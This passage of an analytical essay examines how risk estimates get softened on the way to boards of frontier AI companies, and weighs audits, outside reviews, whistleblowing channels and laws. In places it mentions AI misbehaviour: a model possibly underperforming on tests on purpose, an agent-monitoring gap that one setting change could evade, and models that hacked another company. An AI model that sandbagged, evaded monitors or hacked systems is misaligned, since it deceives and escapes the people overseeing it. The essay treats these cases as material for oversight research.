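- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
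- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of the other factories, where auditors did not expect it. At those factories, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported only 7% of factories as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the colleges found only 19%. The shading rule predicts this pattern, and the repeat readings rule out the alternative explanation that factories were cleaning up just enough to pass.

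The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction came mainly from the dirtiest factories and from water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings, though they give good reasons for thinking those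 readings are genuine.

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Repeat readings alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win business, and random assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some evidence of its effect, but this compares different years rather than randomly chosen groups.

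An inaccurate auditor lost at most about $350 per audit, and the first year had no stated penalty. The deterrence condition helps explain why such small sums were enough. Once a factory could neither hire nor pay its auditor, the auditor had almost nothing to gain from a false report apart from a possible bribe. Similarly, if an evaluator's gain from a launch fell from $10,000 to $500, the penalty required at a 5% audit rate would fall from $200,000 to $10,000.

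### A successor who will see the file

A company can re-check work cheaply by moving people between jobs. Hertzberg and colleagues studied loan officers at a multinational bank in Argentina, which recommended that no officer handle the same borrower for more than three years. Each month, officers rated their borrowers from 1 (safest) to 5.

Near the end of an officer's second year with a borrower, borrowers rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1, once the researchers allowed for other banks' ratings of the same firms. Near the end of the third year, with a handover close, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. Officers who ended up keeping their borrowers also became more accurate, so the prospect of a handover was enough to improve their ratings. Ratings that a computer calculated from the accounts did not improve in this way.

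Reporting bad news hurt the officer who reported it. Officers who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. But the harm to the officer was two to four times as great when a successor exposed the problem. Successors were not penalized for reporting bad news in their first six months, since nobody could blame them for the problem.

An AI company could similarly hand each family of models to a new evaluation lead after every second release. The outgoing lead would know that someone with no stake in the old verdict would soon rerun the tests. Rotation works less well when the evidence is a matter of judgement. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of loan officers, points out that if nobody can verify the information, a bank can't tell whether to blame the officer or the successor, and both may work less hard. An evaluator is likewise harder to hold responsible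 if they leave only an opinion that a model "seems safe" instead of full logs.

Who chooses the next auditor also matters. Gujarat's three-year limit already forced factories to change auditors, but each factory chose the replacement, who had the same reason to be lenient.

### Internal auditors and the people they audit

Large companies in other industries usually have internal auditors, who are employees or contractors that check the company's controls and report to the board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that outside checks on AI companies go beyond particular technical claims to cover governance or compliance with a company's own safety framework. An internal audit team could fill that gap and give the board the assurance that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

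An internal audit team could test models, check the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or examine how the company makes decisions. Testing models gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts and delays releases, and the results go out of date quickly. Audits of decision-making cost less, stay valid for longer, and cover how findings reach the board. For example, an auditor could pick ten findings at random, compare the evaluator's first draft of each with what the board received, and ask whoever made the changes to explain them. This would require little knowledge of machine learning and would not delay a release.

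Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company and bringing in outside specialists where needed. Insiders can see sensitive material that a company would not share with outsiders, and the specialists add some independence. The timing of audits is harder to get right because major models come out roughly every 110 days. An annual audit could find a fault in the approval process after the company had used that process for three more releases.

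Internal auditors face pressure even when they report to the board. Patricia Miller and Larry Rittenberg surveyed nearly 500 heads of internal audit in North America for *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015). More than half said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or change an important finding. The survey relied on self-reports and did not cover AI companies, but its respondents were supposed to have the most independence under their job descriptions.

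At an AI company, the auditor would probably own shares and would depend on executives for staff, information and good working conditions. A flat salary with no equity would remove part of the conflict of interest. The board's independent members could also decide on the chief auditor's pay and dismissal, which would give executives less power to pressure the auditor into dropping a finding.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

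Outside reviewers have started to examine safety cases as well as models. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents.

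The first claim in the safety case is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the natural tendency of people who write a safety case to look for evidence that supports it.

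The reviewers found problems with the safety case before they reached the evidence. It did not define severe harm, and it did not say whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research. A board member who read "the model cannot cause severe harm" would not know which harms, users or decision the sentence referred to.

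The reviewers then challenged the first step with examples of great damage that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a hostile model could get away with deliberate sabotage. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because if ordinary checks let through a mistake that large, they might also let through an attack that looked like a mistake.

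On the second step, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack these abilities in real use. This was partly because the company had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

Barrett and colleagues also praised the case for being unusually explicit and said, fairly, that its gaps reflected the state of the field. They could criticise the argument in such detail only because Google DeepMind had published it. A company that publishes a vague summary gives reviewers much less to criticise, so if harsh public reviews become common, some companies may disclose less.

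The review could find gaps in reasoning but not altered evidence. If somebody at Google DeepMind had left out the worst test runs, the six reviewers, working from the published paper, would have had no way to know. The review also appeared in April 2026, ten months after the date on the model's documentation, which was too late to influence the original release.

### Anthropic's rules for choosing a reviewer

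METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic. Barrett and colleagues call these reviews the closest precedent for their own, and say one of the main differences is that they themselves had limited contact with the developer. Closer contact lets a reviewer ask for missing evidence, which makes omissions easier to catch. It also gives the reviewer something to lose, since the company can stop answering questions.

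Anthropic has written rules to deal with this. Reviewers must have experience of dangerous-capability tests and of the ways such tests can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, such as revenue, reputation and success that do not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have financial interests in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. The company consults its board on the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

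The Trust's approval is the most useful of these rules, because the trustees have no financial stake in a launch. But Anthropic still proposes the candidates, so the trustees can refuse a lenient reviewer but can't choose a strict one themselves. The word "entirely" also makes for a weak test, since an organisation that earns 80% of its income from AI companies would pass it and would still hesitate to offend them.

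At least one outside reviewer sees each section of the Risk Report with only legally necessary redactions. Reviewers can publish criticism of the report or of the company's conduct during the review, as long as they reveal nothing confidential. They also judge whether the public version omits anything relevant to their disagreements with the company.

Outside review is compulsory only when the Trust asks for it, or when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that coincides with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, but Anthropic itself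 decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold.

This gives the company another reason to prefer concluding that a model falls just short of a threshold it has already described as hard to judge. If it reaches that conclusion, it can redact heavily without having to get an outside review, unless the Trust intervenes. Anthropic does say it is working toward regular reviews, and it could commission one at any time.

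The review also comes late, normally after executives have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may later require this. A separate outside review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. That review could reveal a missing report, but it could miss an estimate softened at every layer, because Anthropic would still have followed the procedures.

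### Levels of assurance, and who would audit the auditors

An "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's summary to searching its records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much an auditor has verified. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

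Grading would help a board that receives an outside opinion, since a first-level audit may repeat any slant already in the company's figures. Grading alone would not make auditors more honest. To encourage honesty, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Under their proposal, a new body would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees financial auditors in the United States. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI systems or provide assurance, which could gain from the demand the proposal would create.

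Comparing these arrangements with Gujarat's shows where they are weakest.

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who re-checks the work | What a harsh reviewer stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the reform | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | Future business |
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Very little, and accuracy pays |
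| Review by Barrett and colleagues | The reviewers themselves | Apparently not Google DeepMind | Any reader of the published case | Goodwill, and perhaps later access |
| Anthropic's outside review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | The policy doesn't say | Nobody in particular | Perhaps the next invitation |
| Internal audit | The company | The company | Outside specialists, if the board asks them to | Promotion, budget and good relations |
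| Audits with assurance levels | Usually the company, on standard terms | Usually the company, until someone finds an alternative | A proposed oversight body | Future clients, if the standard terms fail |

The selection of auditors has received the most attention, and re-checking their work the least. Gujarat already required auditors to have qualifications and certificates that could be revoked, but auditors still reported false figures because nobody repeated their measurements. An accreditation body that only inspects auditors' paperwork could fail in the same way, while one that repeated a random fifth of their tests would have a good chance of catching a lenient auditor.

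AI evaluations are easier to re-check than factory emissions in one respect. Emissions change from day to day, but a company can save the exact version of a model that the first team tested, along with its instructions and tools. A second team could run the same test months later and repeat it enough times to tell whether a difference in results came from chance or a misleading report. Repeating tests can check claims about test scores and safeguards, but honest experts can still disagree about a broader verdict.

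Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and fewer still have the security that a developer would demand before sharing one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all able to measure smoke. If only four AI reviewers qualified, a lottery would send each of them back to the same company about one time in four, and a reviewer who expected to return might still want to stay on good terms with the company. Paying reviewers from a common fund would at least stop the company from setting their fees.

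The Gujarat regulator could also punish factories. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten, so factories had reason to fear an accurate report. An outside reviewer at Anthropic can embarrass the company in public but can't delay a model, and sends comments to people who may already have approved the model. Better auditing would give the board a more accurate figure, but any change in the company's plans would depend on what the board did with that figure.

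## Channels that bypass the reporting line

An evaluator who knows that a team lead has softened a finding needs a way to tell someone who can act before the launch. A *direct channel* lets a finding reach a decision maker without passing through the reporter's superiors. It may be an anonymous hotline, a right to write to the board, or a private conversation, as when an OpenAI employee took the director Tasha McCauley aside after a board meeting.

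A direct channel carries findings that a superior would have stopped, and it makes stopping them riskier for the superior. In the earlier example, a team lead gained $10,000 by softening a finding and lost $8,000. If the evaluator sends the original figure to the board, the launch is canceled and the lead suffers the full $50,000 of career damage. Softening stops paying once the lead puts the chance of this at about 4%. The channel can therefore keep reports honest even if evaluators hardly ever use it, as long as leads believe that someone might.

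### Why a company might stop staff going over a manager's head

Many companies discourage employees from taking matters to anyone above their immediate boss. The usual explanation is that executives don't have time to hear everyone. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, working paper 2001, final version 2004) offers another explanation, which is that managers who feel threatened by their subordinates may recruit weaker ones.

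In the model, top management hires a manager, who then recruits and trains a worker. A worker who turns out to be better than the manager can prove it, and gets the manager's job if the proof reaches top management. How often the proof gets through depends on how open the company's communication is. If no proof arrives, top management keeps the manager if the team's project succeeds and replaces the manager if it fails.

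A strong recruit makes a weak manager's project more likely to succeed, but may also take the manager's place. Suppose the team succeeds 60% of the time with a strong recruit and 30% of the time with a weak one.

| Chance that the worker's message gets through | Manager keeps the job with a strong worker | Manager keeps the job with a weak worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
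| 80% | 12% | 30% |

Above 50%, the manager is safer with the weak worker. Closing the channel deprives top management of some useful messages but gives the manager a reason to recruit well. The best policy may be a closed channel, an open one or something in between, depending on the numbers. Friebel and Raith prove that a fully closed channel beats a fully open one under three conditions: top management has no control over hiring, later profits matter no more than present ones, and openness has no benefit apart from exposing weak managers.

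The last condition clearly fails at an AI company, where a warning about a dangerous AI system is valuable however good the team lead is. The threat to the lead may also be smaller than in the model. Leads might lose their jobs over a message that they buried a safeguard's failure, but not necessarily over a message that the safeguard fails. The model also predicts more openness where managers would lose little pay if they lost their jobs. AI managers can easily find other work, but they may forfeit unvested shares.

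Friebel and Raith also consider ways to keep the channel open. A company could give severance pay to managers who lose their jobs despite good results, or refuse to promote people into their own boss's position. An AI company could adopt the second rule cheaply, which would also remove one motive for an evaluator to exaggerate their lead's mistakes.

The evidence for the theory is thin. Friebel and Raith quote management writers who warn that bypassed managers become resentful, and infer that companies worry more about those managers than about overloaded executives. They also cite a 1997 survey in which only 9% of 305 firms had subordinates appraise their managers. None of this measures whether open channels lead to worse recruitment.

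### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's RSP Noncompliance and Anti-Retaliation Policy explains how staff can report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. By default, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves releases and interprets the policy for Anthropic. If an evaluator thinks the officer was wrong to decide that marginal risk did not play a "major role" in a release, the complaint goes to that same officer unless the evaluator chooses otherwise.

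Staff who notice the problem can solve it by naming another recipient for their report. Staff can also report anonymously through an outside platform, from a private device if they like, and log in later to answer questions.

An informal conversation does not count as a report. This lets people ask awkward questions without accusing anyone, but an evaluator who mentions a skipped test to the officer over lunch may wrongly believe that the procedure has begun. The board receives quarterly updates, which presumably won't include a lunchtime remark. Even a formal report could reach the board through these updates weeks after the launch it was about.

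The policy's main limit is what it covers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, examined the earlier version from December 2025. It found that the policy covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic dealt with other misconduct under unpublished policies. Suppose an evaluator believes a risk is 30%, the team lead sincerely believes it is 19%, and everyone has followed the rules. The evaluator then has no breach to report. If the estimate is going into a Risk Report, the evaluator can object in the written feedback that the board receives, but may have no such opportunity if a launch happens between reports.

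### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

That evaluator would have a formal way to raise concerns at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". The latter include any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule.

OpenAI staff can take a safety concern to the Compliance team, directly or through an anonymous line the team manages. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts and may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation", which requires a credible allegation that someone may have broken the law or company policy. In an investigation, investigators collect documents and interview people,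 and OpenAI aims to update the person who made the report within 30 days. For safety concerns, it promises only to tell the person when the review is over.

Which of the two procedures applies depends partly on intent. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. An evaluator who finds that a required test is missing seldom knows whether someone skipped it on purpose, but may have to allege that they did to get an investigation.

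The review is still useful because it checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If an evaluator's 30% has become 19% by the time executives see it, Compliance can discover this by comparing two documents, without deciding which figure is correct. But Compliance can also close the matter once it is satisfied that the appropriate people were involved. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that the policy mentions no appeal and no direct route to the board committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. AIWI still considers the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published.

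OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating a colleague. But its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a lead who wanted to punish an evaluator could describe a poor rating in those words.

### What the law protects, and since when

Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is recent. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives January 1, 2026, as the effective date of SB 53, which extended the state's whistleblower rules. In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the general Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, protection against retaliation did not automatically cover reports of these breaches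 until August 2, 2026. Some member states may be slower to implement it, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees if they report a breach of law | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others with a work connection |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of law | A breach of the AI Act |
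| Telling the public | No explicit protection | Protection in limited cases, such as imminent danger to the public |

California's rules can therefore protect an evaluator who reports a danger even when nobody has broken a rule, but only if the danger is extreme. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Our evaluator's 30% is only the chance that testers will break a safeguard. To be sure of protection, the evaluator would also need good reason to think that a broken safeguard could lead to harm on that scale.

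Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), requires them to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and to share reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't have to receive it. The company can't lawfully let a middle manager keep a report from the whole board, though a quarter may be too long to wait. AIWI found no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly sharing in OpenAI's policy, but OpenAI may do both in practice.

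An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This rule is strong for employees, but the state's own penalty is at most $10,000 per violation. LawAI notes that contractors and outside evaluation firms, which companies often use to test models, have no protection. Anonymity may not help much, because the act does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify a reporter. A team lead can guess who wrote to the board if only three people on the team saw the logs of a failed safeguard.

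In Europe, people with a professional connection to a model developer can report directly to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, an anonymous inbox. The office aims to give feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases, so this route is better suited to reporting a pattern of misreporting than to raising a concern about a launch planned for next week.

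### Why people keep bad news to themselves

People dislike delivering bad news even when they face no threat of punishment. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, participants learned that a stranger had news waiting from home. They were more willing to tell the stranger what kind of news it was when it was good, though they weren't responsible for it. An evaluator has more reason to hesitate, since colleagues may well blame the evaluator for any delay the bad news causes.

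The risk of retaliation is hard to measure. AIWI cites research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure doesn't give the odds of retaliation. Most whistleblowers probably tell someone inside the company first, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if internal reports were no riskier than external ones. Friebel and Raith mention a 1979 survey of formal complaint procedures, which found that higher levels of management almost always upheld the manager's decision. Most of the complaints may have been weak, but an employee who knew of this record would have little reason to complain.

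Money can offset some of the risk of reporting. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, estimates that people who report fraud under the US False Claims Act can expect about $140,000, which helps make up for lost income. SB 53 allows an employee who wins a retaliation case to recover legal fees, but pays nothing for the report itself. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model by Lin Nan and Ronghuo Zheng in which very large rewards can do harm. In the model, when outside reporting pays too well, managers stop telling workers about defects, so the workers can neither report nor fix them. The equivalent at an AI company would be executives letting fewer evaluators see the strongest internal models.

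### Employees who doubt that the strongest models are safe

Many people at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried enough about safety to talk to a journalist. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

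OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also cited a delay in pre-training a recent model.

The article is good evidence that staff have serious doubts and discuss them. It can't show how common these doubts are, because its sources were not a random sample of employees. It also leaves out how many people had filed a formal report and what either board had heard. Both chief executives had publicly discussed slowing down, so the general worry had certainly reached them. But an executive can agree that AI is dangerous and still receive a softened estimate of a particular model's risk.

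Employees might think executives are out of touch because reviewers filter what executives hear, or because executives hear everything but weigh it differently. A direct channel would help only in the first case. Companies could help outsiders tell which case applies by publishing how many safety concerns staff raise each year, how many reach the board and how long that takes.

Speaking to the press is risky. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and California's rules don't explicitly protect public disclosure. People who take that risk may have tried the internal channels and failed, or may never have trusted them.

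### Internal reports, lawsuits and fines

The best data on whether internal channels help come from ordinary companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies in the United States to have a system for employees to report accounting concerns. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 of these companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of such systems, which also supplies Anthropic's. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were lower.

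In an earlier version of the study, the researchers quantified the link between lawsuits and use of the internal whistleblowing system, and they summarised the results in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a typical gap.

| Period | Pending lawsuits at the more active company | Total settlements at the more active company |
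|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

These are correlations. If companies had more reports simply because more was going wrong, they should also have had more lawsuits, so the data count against that explanation. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. In one subsample, companies with weaker governance were indeed less likely to use their systems actively. The lawsuits also concerned ordinary corporate trouble, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to rare AI disasters.

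The earlier version found no link between active use of an internal channel and more reports to regulators, which offers some comfort to executives who fear that such a channel will encourage leaks. A lack of reports should worry them more, because a company can receive none by not telling employees that the system exists. In NAVEX Global (2018), the researchers described leadership teams whose stated goal was to receive no reports at all.

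### Too many weak alarms

A board that anyone can write to may receive more than it can read, and much of it may be irrelevant. In the data Stubben and Welch analysed, 54.9% of reports concerned human resources and 8.1% workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting and finance, the subject the law had required the systems to cover. They also mention the worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection. If an AI company had one channel for everything, a report about a failed safeguard could easily get lost among complaints about managers.

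A separate channel for safety findings would carry far fewer reports. If a company had 200 people testing models and each wrote one page a year to the board, the board would receive about 50 pages a quarter, which a director could read in about two hours. Few evaluators would write that often if they first had to raise the matter with their team lead, as OpenAI encourages its staff to do.

Directors can therefore handle the volume, but they may start to skim if only two of those 50 pages describe a real danger. Someone could sort the reports for them, but that person becomes another layer. This added layer is less risky if the sorter gains nothing from a launch and the directors can see a list of what the sorter set aside.

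Team leads may also become too reluctant to stop alarms. The 4% chance that was enough to deter a lead from softening a sound finding also applies to a lead who has good reason to think an alarm comes from a broken test. If being bypassed is always embarrassing, the safest course is to forward every alarm, and the board loses the lead's judgement. Directors can reduce that pressure by asking leads to record why they stopped an alarm, and by backing those whose reasons were sound even when an evaluator bypassed them.

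## A reporting line redesigned, step by step

Suppose the invented company decides to rebuild its reporting line. Its three layers lose about half of all serious findings on the way to the board, and they report a 30% risk as 15.4%.

The company has no tested plan to copy. Researchers have mostly studied the remedies separately and outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists unsolved problems at each stage of managing AI risk but leaves out communication, recording and reporting to keep the scope manageable.

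### The evaluator's own estimate, unedited

The company first requires evaluators to write down a probability and a short reason before they discuss a result with their team lead. The timing matters because auditors who knew a partner's view beforehand read the evidence as more favourable to it. The estimate then goes to the board automatically, next to the reviewed report. Even if the evaluator lowers the figure by a fifth, the directors see 24% beside the executives' 15.4% and can ask why the figure fell.

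Sending information to decision makers automatically works better than giving them a right to ask for it. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, Grossman (2014) had participants choose how to divide money. They weren't initially told whether the option that paid them most would hurt someone else. When they had to click to find out, 45% stayed ignorant. When they had to click either way, 25% did, and when they had to click to *avoid* finding out, only 3% did. Directors have more at stake than these participants, but a board committee that has to request information is in much the same position as the participants who had to click to find out.

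An unedited figure can still rest on evidence chosen to flatter. In an experiment by Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), senders chose which checkable evidence to show a receiver, and this selection often distorted communication more than concealment did. The company therefore attaches a list of every test the evaluator ran, so a director can see that the report discusses only three of the twelve tests.

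If the company makes 40 risk estimates a year and each takes a page, this adds only 40 pages of reading a year. A bigger problem is that some first estimates will come from broken tests, and a director may be alarmed by a figure that the team lead was right to correct, so directors still get the reviewed report too.

### A log of later changes

To discourage softening, anyone who changes the estimate or the text around it now has to enter their name and a reason in a log. In the earlier example, raising the chance of tracing an edit to the team lead from 10% to 50% was enough to make softening a losing choice. That example is arithmetic rather than evidence, and the log can deter only people who know about it. The European bank recorded every attempt its loan officers made, but few of them knew, so the archive deterred almost nobody.

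OpenAI has already committed to part of this. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company said it would document relevant reports to its Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. A record that starts with those reports would miss any changes a team lead made before they reached the group.

A dispute over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows what a fuller log could settle. Lawsuits described by Claims Journal (2026) allege that OpenAI's automated system flagged the future suspect's account about eight months before the shooting, that an internal safety team recommended going to the police, and that company leaders vetoed the idea. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the suits blame OpenAI's global affairs team and that OpenAI denies the claims. In an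 earlier Wall Street Journal account, summarised by Fortune (2026), about a dozen staff members debated whether to go to the police and decided against it. These versions disagree about who made the decision, which a log with names and reasons would record.

Some reviewers will look for ways around the log. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which people with a conflict of interest preferred evasion to a direct lie, especially when they could tell part of the truth. A lead who has to sign every edit may delay findings instead of editing them, or may log a real change as "clarified wording". The log therefore also has to record when each finding arrived, when it left and how often someone sent it back. Keeping the log takes a few minutes per change, and cautious reviewers will no longer make some useful corrections.

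### Rewards for launching, looking and forecasting

Next, the company stops giving launch rewards to people who approve findings and raises their salaries instead. It has to do the same for evaluators, or the unedited estimate may be of little use. In the model of shading, an evaluator who believes the risk is 30% and gains $10,000 from a launch reports just under 20%. The new system would pass that figure to the board unchanged. If the gain falls to $500, the evaluator reports 30%.

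The evidence for this step is fairly strong, though it comes from other industries. Loan officers with lending targets manipulated applications near the cut-off. In Gujarat, false reports fell by about 80% after reforms that included no longer letting factories control their auditors' pay. The company will probably have to offer more than $10,000 in extra salary to replace each $10,000 of expected gain, since ambitious people join AI companies partly for the shares. It also can't remove the hope of promotion or a founder's existing stake.

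The company then gives evaluators credit for well-founded investigations that find nothing. This is meant to address problems that go unreported because nobody looked for them. Auditing experiments have produced conflicting results on whether superiors penalise such work, and occasional rewards have made auditors less sceptical. The company therefore gives the credit routinely, once a colleague on another team has approved the plan. It will have to pay for more investigations, at $60,000 each, and most of them will find nothing.

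Scoring forecasts comes next and takes little work to start, because the evaluators already write down probabilities. The company picks questions that a repeat evaluation will answer within a few months and publishes each evaluator's record internally. Scoring also reveals honest errors, which neither a log nor a change in pay would do. Paying students for accurate budgets cut their budget slack from 41% to 4%, but those students were forecasting their own output. The evidence is weaker for probabilities, which many people misreported even when honesty paid best.

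### An auditor whom the executives don't choose

The independent directors now select an auditor and pay the fee from a budget that the executives don't control. Each year the auditor repeats eight of the 40 tests, chosen at random. Gujarat is again the best evidence, although the reforms there were introduced together.

The law requires less than this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Because the developer chooses the auditor, it can still look for a lenient one.

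Charnock and colleagues go further and propose independent evaluators who work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, so changing a single setting let an agent avoid it entirely. An outsider reading a safety case would have had little chance of finding this gap.

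Evaluators inside a company can still have limited access. When METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which its models had hacked another company, they could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with public reports at least quarterly, and want serious or unresolved concerns to reach the board or a similar body. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators. The drawbacks include the staff time required, some risk to trade secrets, and false alerts when evaluators test live systems.

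### A direct channel and its false alarms

The last step is a direct channel to the board, open to all staff. Suppose it carries half of all serious findings, whether or not the reporting line has lost them. Added to the original line, it raises the chance that a serious finding reaches the board from 0.51 to

1 − 0.49 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76

In a year with 10 serious findings, the board hears about 7.6 of them instead of 5.1.

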